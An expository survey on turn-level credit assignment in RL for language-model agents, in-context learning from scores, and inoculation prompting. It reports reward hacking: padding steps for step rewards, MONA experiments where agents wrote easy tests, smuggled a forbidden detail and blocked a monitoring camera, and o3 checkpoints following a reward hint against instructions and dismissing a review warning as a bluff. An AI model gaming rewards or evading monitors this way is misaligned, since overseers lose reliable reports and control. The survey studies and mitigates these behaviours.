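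These results concern choosing between answers. Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not train the model that wrote the solutions, and a reward model that chooses well may still be a poor source of reward for training. Suppose the reward model overrates a kind of faulty solution that the language model writes once in 10,000 attempts. If the reward model picks from 100 solutions per problem, it will encounter the faulty kind in about 1% of problems. If it supplies the reward for training, each faulty solution gets a high advantage, so the language model writes more of them, and they may eventually become common. However, training can make better use of step rewards than selection can, because step rewards can indicate which tokens to change.

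In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model trained with GRPO, the Chinese company DeepSeek explained why it did not use process reward models. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be unreliable, and human labelling is too slow at scale. DeepSeek also warned that a learned process reward model leads to reward hacking, and that retraining it takes more resources and complicates the whole training procedure. The company still considered such models useful for ranking answers or guiding a search, but thought they brought too little benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning to justify the extra computation.

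### Where a turn's reward can come from

Agents that use tools have clearer steps than written reasoning does, because each tool call ends a turn. But a designer still needs a way to evaluate the turn. The simplest is to ask another language model. Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated*, trained agents in a simulated world where an eight-billion-parameter model played both the user and the tools. In one experiment, the same model also scored each of the agent's turns, and the score r determined the turn's advantage:

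- (r + 1)/2 if r is 0 or more
- (r − 1)/2 if r is negative

Tang and colleagues' formula converts a score of 1 to an advantage of 1 and a score of −1 to an advantage of −1. But it converts a neutral score of 0 to an advantage of 0.5, so training makes mediocre turns more likely. GRPO avoids this by comparing each reward with the group's average. Tang and colleagues call their formula naive and note that its advantages may not average zero.

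A method can also divide the final reward between the turns, as *RUDDER* does for the steps of a game. In *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a second language model to predict the final result. Each token gets a number based on how likely this model makes it compared with a fixed reference model, and the numbers add up to the prediction. A turn's score is the sum of the numbers for its tokens. One version of the method then divides the final reward in proportion to e raised to each turn's score. If a conversation receives a reward of 0.8 and its three turns score 2, 1 and 0, they get about 0.53, 0.20 and 0.07. A temperature setting can make the division more equal or give nearly all the reward to the highest-scoring turn. If the final reward is 0, every turn gets 0, however useful it was.

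Neither method directly measures how much a turn improves the agent's chance of success. A designer could measure this by restarting the task many times from just before and just after the turn, the method that Jia and colleagues examined. If 3 of 10 attempts succeed from the point before a search and 6 of 10 succeed from the point after it, the search earns +0.3. But this multiplies the number of attempts that training requires.

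Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, replace the restarts with a cheaper estimate. They keep a frozen copy of the model from before training and measure how predictable the correct answer is to this copy after each tool call. Let ℓₖ be the average log-probability of the correct answer's tokens after k calls. The remaining gap is

dₖ = −ℓₖ + 0.1

and the next turn earns a credit of ln(dₖ / dₖ₊₁). The table gives an example.

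| Turn | Log-probability afterwards | Gap afterwards | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | −3.9 | 4 | |
| Search that lists some links | −3.9 | 4 | 0 |
| Open a page | −1.9 | 2 | 0.69 |
| Find a passage on the page | −0.9 | 1 | 0.69 |

Each credit is the change in ln(d₀ / dₖ), so halving the gap always earns ln 2, or 0.69. When the credits are added up, the middle terms cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping, leaving the final value minus the first. An agent that reduces the gap from 4 to 1 therefore earns a total of ln 4, or 1.39, by any route. If it opens a misleading page that doubles the gap, it loses 0.69, then regains that amount when it recovers. Extra turns add nothing to the total unless they reduce the final gap.

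The same holds for any progress score, such as the one Chen and colleagues used. If a checker rates four successive drafts of a document 2, 5, 4 and 7, the changes are +3, −1 and +3, which add up to 7 − 2 = 5. Unlike potential-based shaping, *TRACE* lets the agent keep the final value, so training also rewards the agent for making the answer predictable.

In the table, the search gets no credit, although the agent could not have opened the page without it. Tao and colleagues therefore give each turn a weighted average of its own credit and the credits of the next two turns, with weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. The search then gets (0.8 × 0.69 + 0.64 × 0.69)/2.44, or about 0.41. With this averaging, credits no longer cancel exactly, because a pointless turn just before an informative one now gets credit too. The credit has only a small influence on training, because each token's advantage is its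 GRPO advantage plus 0.2 times its turn's credit. Turns near the end of an attempt also get an additional share of the outcome.

The answer's predictability is an imperfect substitute for the agent's chance of success. The frozen model may assign the answer a high probability given a page that the agent later misreads. The method also needs a short, known answer, so it would be harder to apply to an agent that writes reports.

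### Gains and losses in experiments

*An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tested a much simpler extra reward. The agents answered factual questions using a search engine. An attempt with a wrong final answer earned an additional 0.1 if it followed the required format and one of the retrieved passages contained the correct answer. The table compares this bonus with the other methods. Scores are percentages and comparable only within a row.

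| Task and model size | Without the finer reward | With it | Finer reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard web search, 4 billion parameters | 30.0 | 35.6 | *TRACE* |
| Hard web search, 30 billion | 36.4 | 42.6 | *TRACE* |
| Mathematics with code, 7 billion | 49.8 | 51.3 | GTPO |
| Multi-turn tool use, 4 billion | 35.62 | 33.00 | Score for each turn |
| Factual questions, 3 billion, PPO | 38.9 | 34.0 | Retrieval bonus |
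| Factual questions, 3 billion, GRPO | 38.2 | 38.5 | Retrieval bonus |
| Factual questions, 7 billion, PPO | 43.4 | 41.9 | Retrieval bonus |
| Factual questions, 7 billion, GRPO | 42.0 | 41.0 | Retrieval bonus |

The web search results are the best evidence for turn-level reward because Tao and colleagues changed only how training assigned credit, keeping the model, training data, tools and final reward the same. The improvement also carried over to three tests on the open web, although the agents had trained on a fixed collection of documents. Across all four tests, the average score rose from 29.5 to 34.0 for the smaller model and from 32.5 to 38.1 for the larger one.

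But the results depended heavily on the details of the design. When each turn's credit included too many later turns, the smaller model scored 28.9, slightly below ordinary GRPO. Giving the turn credit too much weight lowered the score to 31.1. Each variation was trained only once, so small differences between them may be due to chance. A rival method, which compares actions that different attempts took from the same state, scored 27.7 with the smaller model and 33.0 with the larger, also below GRPO. Two attempts at a web search may rarely pass through exactly the same state, which would leave this method with little to compare.

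The gain from GTPO is smaller and harder to interpret. A single formatting error cancelled the whole reward for a correct answer in the GRPO runs but subtracted only 0.1 in the GTPO runs, so the more lenient penalty may explain part of the improvement. GTPO also gave failed attempts up to 0.5 for code that resembled the code in successful ones. Ding and colleagues added GTPO's three parts one at a time and tested each version on two sets of problems. The average score rose from 43.9 with GRPO to 46.2 with turn-level rewards, fell to 45.3 when they added discounting, and reached 46.9 with all three parts.

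GTPO also did better than GRPO on tests of reasoning and programming, by 47.9 to 46.1 on average. But on two of the five mathematics sets, the original model did better than either trained model when it answered without tools. On SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, it solved 93.8%, compared with 89.8% after GTPO and 87.4% after GRPO.

The tool-use experiment is weak evidence against turn-level reward. On the multi-turn tasks, the agent trained on turn scores reached 33.00, which is within the 95% interval for the agent trained on final rewards (32.38 to 39.00). The untrained model scored 32.12, so training on turn scores barely helped. Each form of reward did slightly better on one of the two sets of single-turn tasks. Besides being calculated with a faulty formula, the turn scores replaced the final reward, whereas *TRACE* adds its credits to the final reward. An agent trained only on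 turn scores has no direct incentive to finish the task if its individual turns score well.

The retrieval bonus lowered the average in three of four comparisons and raised it slightly in the other. Jin and colleagues conclude that agents already learn to write useful search queries from the final reward. They also found that larger bonuses hurt performance more. However, the bonus was added to the total reward for the attempt and not to the search that had earned it, so the experiment didn't test giving each turn its own reward. The bonus also reduced the difference in reward between right and wrong answers. In the runs with the seven-billion-parameter model, a well-formatted wrong answer earned 0.4 without the bonus and 0.5 with it, half as much as a correct one.

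In the same study, a reward for following the required format helped some models a great deal. With PPO, it raised the average score of an untuned three-billion-parameter model from 30.3% to 38.9%. This model had not learned to follow instructions, and it could search only if it wrote its query in the right format. Models that had already learned to follow instructions gained less, and some did worse.

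Wang and colleagues also report that their method outperformed outcome-only rewards in mathematics tutoring, document writing and medical advice. A language model simulated the user in these experiments, so the results may not hold for conversations with people.

### Routine turns and signal dilution

In *Drowning in Routine*, Pernot and Retault (2026) analyse when a single reward for the whole attempt makes learning inefficient. They call a turn routine if the agent's choice in that turn does not affect the attempt's likely outcome. For example, a coding agent's choice of which file to repair may decide whether it succeeds, but once it has decided to look at a failing test, running that test alone or the full set matters much less. The decision density ρ is the average share of turns that are not routine.

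Suppose an attempt has one decisive turn and nine routine ones. GRPO gives all ten the same advantage. Each routine action is equally likely to appear in successful and failed attempts, so its positive and negative advantages cancel on average. They do not cancel exactly in any one batch, and the remainder adds noise to the update. If every turn adds the same amount of variance, the update has ten times the variance of the decisive turn alone, which lowers the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. If the exact value of every turn were known, each routine turn would get an advantage of 0 and add no noise.

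Pernot and Retault call this signal dilution. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the benefit of exact turn values grows in proportion to 1/√ρ. If the estimates contain random errors that add noise with variance σ² per turn, the benefit is instead proportional to

1/√(ρ + σ²)

With a density of 0.01 and no errors, this expression equals 10. It falls to 4.5 with σ² = 0.04 and to 2 with σ² = 0.25. At σ² = 0.25, reducing the density further would bring almost no benefit, because errors in the turn values are the main source of noise. The formula holds only if the errors average out. A judge that always gives long messages higher scores would push training in the wrong direction, however many attempts the agent made.

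They tested the theory in an artificial game where an agent has to choose the right door at several points. Between these choices, they inserted up to 50 routine turns that had no effect on the result. With no routine turns, using exact turn values gave a signal-to-noise ratio 2.3 times as high as GRPO's, and when only one turn in 51 mattered, it was 17.4 times as high.

The effect on learning speed was much smaller. With no routine turns, both methods needed about the same number of training steps to reach a reward of 0.9. When one turn in 51 mattered, the method with a single reward per attempt needed 2.1 times as many steps as the turn-level method. However, the turn-level method estimated its values by running extra attempts from each state the agent visited. The step counts exclude these attempts, so its advantage in total computation would be smaller and might disappear.

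Pernot and Retault did not test language models, but their analysis fits the results above fairly well. *TRACE* brought the largest gains, on searches with up to 60 tool calls, many of which were probably routine. GTPO allowed at most three turns, and the agents in the tool-use study trained with at most six, so there was less dilution to remove. However, nobody measured the decision density in these tasks, and the turn rewards also differed in quality. Length alone doesn't cause dilution, so in a long task where every turn matters, GRPO would do nearly as well as a method with exact turn values, without having to estimate them.

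This is consistent with Jia and colleagues' theorem that outcome supervision needs at most polynomially more data, because the theorem concerns a learner that first reconstructs the step rewards, which GRPO does not do.

### How models can exploit step rewards

Rewarding steps also gives a model new ways to earn reward without solving the task. Suppose a process reward model gives each sound step 0.9 points and a correct final answer earns 1 point. A correct five-step solution earns 5.5 points, while a solution that restates obvious facts for 20 steps and never reaches the answer earns 18. Multiplying the step scores, as Lightman and colleagues did to choose between solutions, instead favors solutions with fewer steps. If every step has a 98% chance of being correct, a five-step solution scores 0.90 and a 20-step solution scores 0.67. A model trained on this product could raise its reward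 by writing fewer, longer steps, which would make its mistakes harder to locate.

Rewarding the change in a score avoids rewarding extra steps, but only if the agent also loses reward when the score falls. In the earlier example, if the designer ignored negative changes, the agent would earn 3 points each time a draft improved from 2 to 5. It could then keep spoiling and repairing the draft to earn more, like the bicycle-riding agent that earned reward by riding in circles.

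Even when changes in a score are calculated correctly, the score itself can be faulty, and an agent that makes a bad draft look good to the checker at the end is still rewarded. *TRACE* may have this weakness. The text that the frozen model reads includes the agent's own messages, so an agent might make the correct answer more predictable by listing many possible answers. Tao and colleagues do not report this behaviour, and the final reward would discourage it if it led to wrong answers.

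GRPO can also turn a small bonus into a strong incentive. Suppose all four attempts at a question fail, but two earn 0.5 because they retrieved a relevant passage and the other two earn 0.4. The standard deviation is only 0.05, so the advantages are +1 and −1, as large as if two attempts had been correct. When the model is far from solving the task, the bonus alone determines what it learns. That may be useful if the bonus measures real progress. But Jin and colleagues gave the bonus whenever the retrieved text contained the answer, and an answer such as "1990" appears on many irrelevant pages. This amplification can't explain most of the damage in their study, because the largest loss occurred with PPO, which does not compare attempts in this way.

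### Limiting how far reward flows back

A model can also prepare an exploit in one step and collect the reward in a later one. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that writes tests for a program, then writes the program and earns a reward if it passes the tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses this reward to strengthen both steps, so it teaches the agent to write tests that are easy to pass. Each step may look acceptable to someone who doesn't notice how the first makes the second easier.

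MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Training is myopic in that each action gets credit only for the reward at its own step. On its own, this would give the agent no reason to prepare for later steps. An overseer, either a person or another model, therefore adds a reward for actions that seem likely to be useful later, without waiting to see the results.

The table shows how this could change what the agent learns about writing tests. The numbers are only an illustration.

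| Tests in the first step | Overseer's approval | Chance that the program passes | Credit in ordinary training | Credit in *MONA* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.4 | 0.95 | 1.35 | 0.4 |
| Thorough | 0.7 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.7 |

Ordinary training favours the easy tests even though it includes the overseer's approval, because the later reward outweighs that approval. *MONA* uses the same rewards but favours the thorough tests. In the second step, both methods train the agent to write a program that passes the tests.

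In the experiments with language models, ordinary training taught the agent to write easy tests, and *MONA* prevented this. In another task, a model summarised a loan application and then made a decision based only on the summary. The summary was supposed to leave out a sensitive detail, but the reward favoured decisions that used it. Ordinary training taught the model to include the detail in a disguised form, and *MONA* did not.

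The third experiment used a simulated grid where the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera monitored the hole, and the episode ended once it detected a box. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push in others for extra reward. With *MONA*, it learned the intended behaviour. Blocking the camera brought extra reward only several steps later, and the overseer gave no approval for it.

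The protection depends on where one step ends and the next begins. If the agent writes the tests and the program in a single step, the reward for passing again reinforces writing easy tests. The overseer's approval must also not depend on later events. If the overseer approves tests only after the program has passed them, the later reward influences the first step. *TRACE* limits each turn's credit to the next two turns, but it doesn't offer the same protection because the final reward still affects every token.

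*MONA* also can't prevent an exploit that takes only one step, such as a message that directly misleads the overseer. And it requires judging every step, which takes more work than checking the final result.

The main drawback of *MONA* is that the agent learns only long-term strategies whose steps the overseer can recognise as useful. Suppose an unusual first move leads to success 90% of the time and a conventional one 60% of the time, but the overseer expects the opposite. With ordinary training, the agent can discover from the results that the unusual move is better, while with *MONA* it will learn the conventional one. In exchange, the designer avoids harmful strategies that the overseer would not have noticed.

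## Language models that read about their reward

A language model can receive its reward as text. The prompt contains its earlier attempts and their scores, which the model reads before it tries again. Its weights stay fixed, so any improvement has to come from the prompt. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether the scores cause the improvement or the attempts alone are enough.

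### What the prompt contains

In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) tested the method on the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote the solutions. The same model, with a different prompt, scored each step by whether the remaining numbers could still make 24. It gave 3 if this was certain, 1 if it was likely and 0 if it was impossible. The table shows an attempt with 4, 9, 10 and 13 as it appears in the next prompt.

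| Line of the attempt | Number after the word "Reward" |
|---|---|
| 9 + 10 = 19, leaving 4, 13 and 19 | 3 |
| 19 − 13 = 6, leaving 4 and 6 | 3 |
| 6 + 4 = 10 | 0 |
| Answer: ((9 + 10) − 13) + 4 = 10 | 6 |

The first two steps are sound, and the model could have finished by multiplying 4 by 6. The step scores show where the attempt went wrong. The 6 on the last line has the same label as the step scores, but it is their sum. With only that total, the model would have to find the faulty step itself.

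Each new prompt contains the task, an instruction, and as many earlier attempts as will fit. In one version, the prompts alternate between an instruction to give a completely different answer and an instruction to give one that can earn a higher reward. In another, the model chooses between the two.

### Improvement as scored attempts accumulate

Song and colleagues compared this method with three others. Best-of-N makes many independent attempts and keeps the best one. With Self-Refine, the model critiques its own answers, and with Reflexion it writes reflections on its attempts and their rewards. The table shows the share of Game of 24 problems that each method solved at least once in 50 attempts. For ScienceWorld, it shows the best score reached on each task, averaged over 30 tasks. ScienceWorld is a text game in which the player carries out simple science experiments for up to 100 points.

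| Method | Game of 24 | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Scored attempts, alternating instruction | 90% | 88 |
| Scored attempts, model chooses | 84% | 87 |
| Self-Refine | 47% | 83 |
| Best-of-N | 49% | 75 |
| Reflexion | 44% | 74 |

The advantage was smaller in some other tests. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the open model Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode solved 80% with scored attempts and 83% with Self-Refine.

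These comparisons show that the whole procedure works well, but they don't separate the effect of the scores from that of the attempts and instructions. To find out what the scores contribute, Song and colleagues set every reward in the prompt to 0, and performance dropped. It also dropped when the prompt included only the last three attempts. However, the zero rewards are still feedback, because they mark even the successful attempts as failures.

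Another experiment used a task whose answers the model could not already know. GPT-4.1 mini received the titles of 30 papers published after its training data ended and had to write their abstracts. The reward was the share of the real abstract's wording that the model's version contained. Best-of-N reached 0.44 after 1,024 attempts, Reflexion reached 0.46, and scored attempts reached 0.59 after 200 rounds. The model must have used the reward, since nothing else in the prompt depended on the real abstract. But this kind of score can also rise as a text gets longer, because extra words can add matches but can't remove any. Unless the abstracts stayed the same length, some of the gain may have come from writing more rather than working out what the papers contained.

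### False scores and missing scores

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, changed the scores and left the attempts alone. They used ScienceWorld and two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, where the reward is the share of tests a program passes. In their main experiment, the model Qwen-3.5-9B worked on 40 tasks from each set under four conditions:

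- true rewards
- flipped rewards, so that the best attempt had the lowest score
- random rewards
- no rewards, only the attempts

All four conditions did clearly better than making each attempt without any record of the others, and they improved along similar curves. Flipped rewards did slightly worse than true ones on the programming problems. On HumanEval+, true rewards raised the final pass rate by an average of 3.7 percentage points over no rewards, with a 95% interval from −5.6 to 13.0. On MBPP+, the difference was 1.4 points, with an interval from −6.4 to 9.1. Kwon and colleagues accept that these intervals don't rule out a small benefit. But the HumanEval+ interval extends to 13 points, which would be a large benefit for many uses, so the experiment can't show that true rewards are useless.

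A second experiment gave six models the same five attempts at each problem and varied only the rewards. In 213 of 360 combinations of model and problem, the attempts did not improve on starting afresh. In another 133, the attempts helped, but true rewards did not beat both random and flipped ones. True rewards beat both in the remaining 14.

That count probably understates the effect of the rewards, because a tie counts against them. If rewards had no effect and ties never occurred, true rewards would still come first in about a third of the 147 improved cases, or 49. The actual count of 14 suggests that many problems produced the same score under every condition, perhaps because the model solved them each time. In the first experiment, where attempts accumulated, true rewards beat both alternatives in half of the improved MBPP+ tasks.

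### Copying what the prompt shows

Kwon and colleagues argue that the model mostly imitates the attempts. They gave Qwen-3.5-9B ten earlier programs for each problem and measured how often it wrote one of them again. Its answers matched one of the ten 16.3% of the time without the programs in the prompt and 34.3% of the time with them. Adding true rewards lowered the rate only to 30.5%. The rate was still about 27% when they labelled every program a failure, and about 30% when they told the model to try a different direction.

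The next table shows how often the model repeated the best and the worst of the ten programs.

| Contents of the prompt | Repeats the worst program | Repeats the best program |
|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Ten programs, no rewards | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Ten programs, true rewards | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Same, but with this program's reward flipped | 3.0% | 1.6% |

The rewards shifted the model towards better programs, but a low score didn't undo the effect of seeing a bad one. The model still repeated the bad program more than three times as often as it would have written it unprompted. Showing the model the best program raised the rate at which it wrote that program by 0.7 percentage points, and adding the true reward raised it by another 1.2. The order of the programs mattered more than either. Moving the best program to the end of the list raised its rate from 3.0% to at least 13%.

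Damaged attempts were also about as useful as intact ones. The average score on MBPP was 0.245 with intact attempts in the prompt, 0.243 when the experimenters shuffled the lines of each program, and 0.242 when they inserted an error that stopped the programs from running. It fell to 0.122 when the prompt contained programs written for other problems. But on ScienceWorld, attempts at other tasks worked about as well as the model's own history, so the evidence that attempts must be at the same task comes mainly from programming.

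Kwon and colleagues conclude that this is in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, and not reinforcement learning. They cite Min and colleagues, who found that even randomly labeled examples could help a model.

### When only the reward can identify the right answer

Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) found in *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* that rewards were essential. Their models sorted short texts, such as messages to a bank, into up to 150 categories. After each answer, the researchers added a sentence to the history recording whether the answer was right. Each text was new, so the model couldn't succeed by repeating or repairing an earlier attempt.

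Qwen2.5-7B improved from 6.2% to 72.2% on Banking77, a set with 77 categories. When the experimenters removed or inverted the rewards, the models hardly improved. In another test, they replaced the category names with arbitrary numbers, so that nothing in a message hinted at the right label. Llama 3.1 8B still improved from 0.8% to 27.6% on a set with 150 categories, and again did not improve without rewards.

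The best results came from prompts that contained only the correct answers. The models did not learn effectively when the prompt contained the complete history, including the mistakes. This fits Kwon and colleagues' finding that models copy what they see. At an accuracy of 6%, a history of 100 answers contains about 94 wrong ones. If a program uses the rewards to delete these, the model can safely imitate the rest without needing to understand rewards.

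One result suggests that the models used the reward sentences themselves. Monea and colleagues also built prompts from a random tenth of the history, redrawn for each message. When these prompts included both right and wrong answers, the models learned somewhat with the reward sentences but hardly at all without them.

The three studies differ in several ways that could explain their results:

| | Song and colleagues | Kwon and colleagues | Monea and colleagues |
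|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Number puzzles, writing, science game, mathematics | Short programs, science game | Sorting texts into categories |
| Main models | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Qwen-3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 |
| Earlier attempts in the prompt | At the same problem | At the same problem | At other examples of the task |
| Form of the reward | Step scores and total, or one score | One score per attempt | Sentence after each answer |
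| Result without informative rewards | Less improvement | About the same improvement | Almost no improvement |

The most likely explanation is how much the model can work out without the reward. A programming problem describes what the program should do, so a model can often judge an earlier attempt by reading it, but it can't judge an arbitrary category number this way. Improvement as scores accumulate therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is learning from them. Designers can check by running the same prompts with the scores removed.

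The form of the reward may also matter. In ScienceWorld, Song and colleagues printed a reward after every action, while Kwon and colleagues gave only each episode's total, which makes it much harder to tell which actions helped. But the studies also used different models and prompts, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the reward's form. Kwon and colleagues also tried replacing the numbers with four verbal grades, from "failure" to "success". Flipping the grades made performance worse than with true grades, although flipping the numbers had made no clear difference.

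### Raw histories and summaries

A prompt can also present a long history as a list of events or as a summary. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) compared the two in a task where the model had to find the best of five buttons by trying them. One button gave a reward 60% of the time and each of the others 40%. The raw history listed every press and its reward, while the summary gave the number of presses and the average reward for each button.

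The summary keeps everything relevant to this task, because the buttons' chances never change, so the order of the presses doesn't matter. It only does the arithmetic for the model. The table shows how often GPT-4 went the second half of 100 rounds without choosing the best button, which usually means that it had permanently stopped choosing it.

| History | Hint to explore | Reasoning before the answer | Runs that abandoned the best button |
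|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | No | 50% |
| Summary | No | No | 60% |
| Raw | No | Yes | 50% |
| Raw | Yes | No | 70% |
| Summary | Yes | Yes | 30% |
| Summary | Yes | Yes, with an extra reminder | 0% |

Each row covers only ten runs, so the difference between 50% and 60% is a single run. The summary alone didn't help. Of the combinations of model and prompt Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested, only the one in the last row explored successfully. Two others didn't abandon the best button, but only because they kept pressing all five about equally often.

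In a longer test with 200 rounds and 40 runs, GPT-4 had the hint, the reasoning and the reminder in every run. It abandoned the best button in 12% of runs with the raw history and 3% with the summary. But the median run with the raw history earned slightly more, because the model spent fewer rounds on bad buttons. The summary helps by making a permanent mistake less likely, which matters more in longer tasks.

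*EVOLvE* (2024) takes this further with a prompt that adds two numbers to each action's summary, one for how good the action seems and one for how much there is to gain from trying it again. A standard bandit algorithm calculates both. The model has little left to do except combine them, so success with such a prompt is weaker evidence of the model's own ability to explore.

*Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025) later found that models could use a history to choose a good action in small tasks but did worse in moderately large ones. Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested models from 2023, and current models may need less help with a raw history.

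A designer who summarizes rewards must also know what to leave out. In the button task from *LatentGym*, where the best button alternated between red and purple, average rewards would make both look equally good and hide the alternation, which a raw list would preserve. In the bucket game, each bucket's average likewise doesn't show which one is open. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also point out that when the best action depends on the situation and there are many situations, the model may meet each one only a few times, so averages for each would hardly shorten the history.

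One of Song and colleagues' ScienceWorld prompts shows how the choice between step rewards and running totals could matter, though neither they nor Kwon and colleagues compared the two. The agent earned 3 points for going to the bathroom and 66 for focusing on the water there. It then tried to use a cup in a way the game didn't recognize, and earned 0. As running totals, these rewards would be 3, 69 and 69, so the useless action would appear beside a high number. A model could recover the step rewards by subtracting each total from the next, but one that tends to copy actions with high numbers beside them might copy the useless one.

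### A field called "reward" and a field called "cost"

Training can also change how a model responds to the word "reward" in a prompt. The forum post *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes tests of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and two earlier versions of it. The earlier versions came from different points in reinforcement learning aimed at improving the model's abilities, before any safety training. The prompt contained a direct instruction and a hint that an odd number would earn the reward. The experimenters measured how often the model followed the hint instead of the instruction.

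The version from late in training did this more than the early version or the released o3. Whether the models followed the hint depended heavily on the field's name. They followed it when the field was called a "reward", and increasingly did so for a "score" or a "grade" as training went on, but not for a "cost" or a "loss".

This shows that the models don't follow every conspicuous hint. It doesn't show that they ignore costs, because when an odd number raises a cost, avoiding the cost and obeying the instruction lead to the same answer. The models also didn't follow the hint when the field was an "evaluation", a word that isn't clearly negative, so the pattern doesn't depend only on whether the word is good or bad.

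The late version sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt stated that doing so would be misaligned and unwanted. It also decoded a hint written in Brainfuck, a programming language known for being extremely hard to read. When the prompt warned that a person would review its reasoning if it broke the instructions, it sometimes reasoned that the warning was a bluff.

The post cautions that these results are hard to interpret because the prompts are ambiguous and the model considers many readings of them. In the comments, one reader argued that a model with a hidden long-term goal would probably avoid such an obvious exploit, so the behaviour suggests the model wants reward in the current episode. The experimenter replied that the model's reasoning was too convoluted to tell. They also disagreed about why the released o3 followed the hint less often. Safety training may have reduced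 the tendency, but the experimenter thought o3 had partly learned to recognise tests.

### Describing bad behaviour in the training prompt

The wording of a prompt during training can affect how far a learned behaviour spreads. Betley and colleagues found that a model trained on examples of insecure code also began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. The effect was weaker when the examples presented the insecure code as educational. That code could be just as insecure, but the assistant was doing what the user wanted.

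Tan, Woodruff and colleagues turned this into a general method in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). They add an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, then leave the instruction out when the model is in use. The training is supervised, so the model learns to reproduce example answers and gets no reward.

In a simple test, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. Without any added instruction, the model learned both habits. When every training example began with an instruction to speak Spanish, the trained model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was to use capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

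In another test, half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. After ordinary training, the model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When only the Spanish examples included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model reliably answered in French.

Tan and colleagues then tried to prevent emergent misalignment from three sets of examples: insecure code, reward hacking, and unpopular tastes in art and music. Adding a sentence that described the assistant as malicious and evil to each set greatly reduced harmful answers to other questions. The models still showed the narrow behaviour they had learned from the examples, even without the sentence, so a model trained on examples of reward hacking would still hack rewards.

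### Why the instruction might work

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the training examples less surprising. Suppose a model answers in Spanish 1% of the time, and every training example is in Spanish. Training has to raise that rate by 99 percentage points, and the simplest way may be to make the model answer in Spanish everywhere. If an instruction already gets the model to answer in Spanish 95% of the time, training has to raise the rate by only 5 points, so there is much less pressure to change what the model does without the instruction.

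This also explains why the content of the instruction matters. For insecure code, a sentence saying that the model's code often has subtle errors worked, but a similar one that mentioned code without mentioning errors did not. In another test, Tan and colleagues first taught Qwen2.5-7B that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and another called Alice writes in capitals. They then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals. Telling the model that it was Bob worked about as well as telling it to speak Spanish, so the instruction can work through an association the model learned earlier. Telling it that it was Alice had a much weaker effect than asking for capitals directly, which the explanation doesn't account for.

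In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers and colleagues derive a practical test from the same idea. The more strongly an instruction brings out the unwanted behaviour before training, the less of it should remain after training with that instruction. Developers can therefore compare many instructions with little compute and train only with the best one.

Goal misgeneralisation shows that several rules can fit the same training examples, and an instruction of this kind appears to make a model more likely to learn "do this when asked" than "always do this". The main objection is that after learning to misbehave when asked, a model may also do so when something else in a prompt resembles the request. Tan and colleagues found that other instructions, including some that only mentioned writing code, could still bring out broad misalignment fairly easily in their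 treated models. Even without such instructions, the models occasionally gave misaligned answers.

The method can have side effects. Asking GPT-4.1 for Spanish during training also made it worse at learning to write in capital letters, although this did not happen with Qwen2.5-7B. Small changes in wording can also matter. Instructions that mentioned malice prevented almost all of the emergent misalignment from insecure code, and those that mentioned only being evil were somewhat less effective.

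Tan and colleagues tested only supervised training, so their results don't show what would happen if a model discovered an exploit during reinforcement learning. They cite Azarbal and colleagues, who found that a similar change to the prompts could reduce exploitation of faulty rewards during reinforcement learning.

An instruction also fails if the model refuses to follow it. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions of this kind often failed to bring out either the narrow bad behaviour, such as poor medical advice, or broader misalignment, possibly because the untrained model rejected harmful requests. The experimenters tried ten rewordings of one instruction. The most effective one, which asked the model to play a villainous and wicked adviser, brought out more misalignment than the original.

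## Human learning with trial-by-trial, summary and global feedback

Like a language model with fixed weights, people in an experiment have to work out what the scores they read mean for their next choice. Experimenters can report the result of each choice, summarise the results of many choices, or compare a person's earnings with the most they could have earned. Some tasks mislead people even when they see each reward immediately, and a summary doesn't always correct the mistake.

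### Two buttons and a hidden history

Neth, Sims and Gray (2006), in *Melioration Dominates Maximization*, asked 30 students to press one of two buttons 800 times. Each press earned 2 cents or nothing. The chance of a reward depended on the button and on h, the share of the last ten presses that went to what can be called the short-run button:

- short-run button: 1 − (2/3)h
- long-run button: 2/3 − (2/3)h

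The short-run button is always more likely to pay, by 1/3. But each press raises h by 1/10 for the next ten presses, which lowers the chance of a reward on each of them by 1/15, whichever button the student presses, for a total loss of 2/3 of a reward. Choosing the short-run button therefore gains 0.67 cents now and loses 1.33 cents later.

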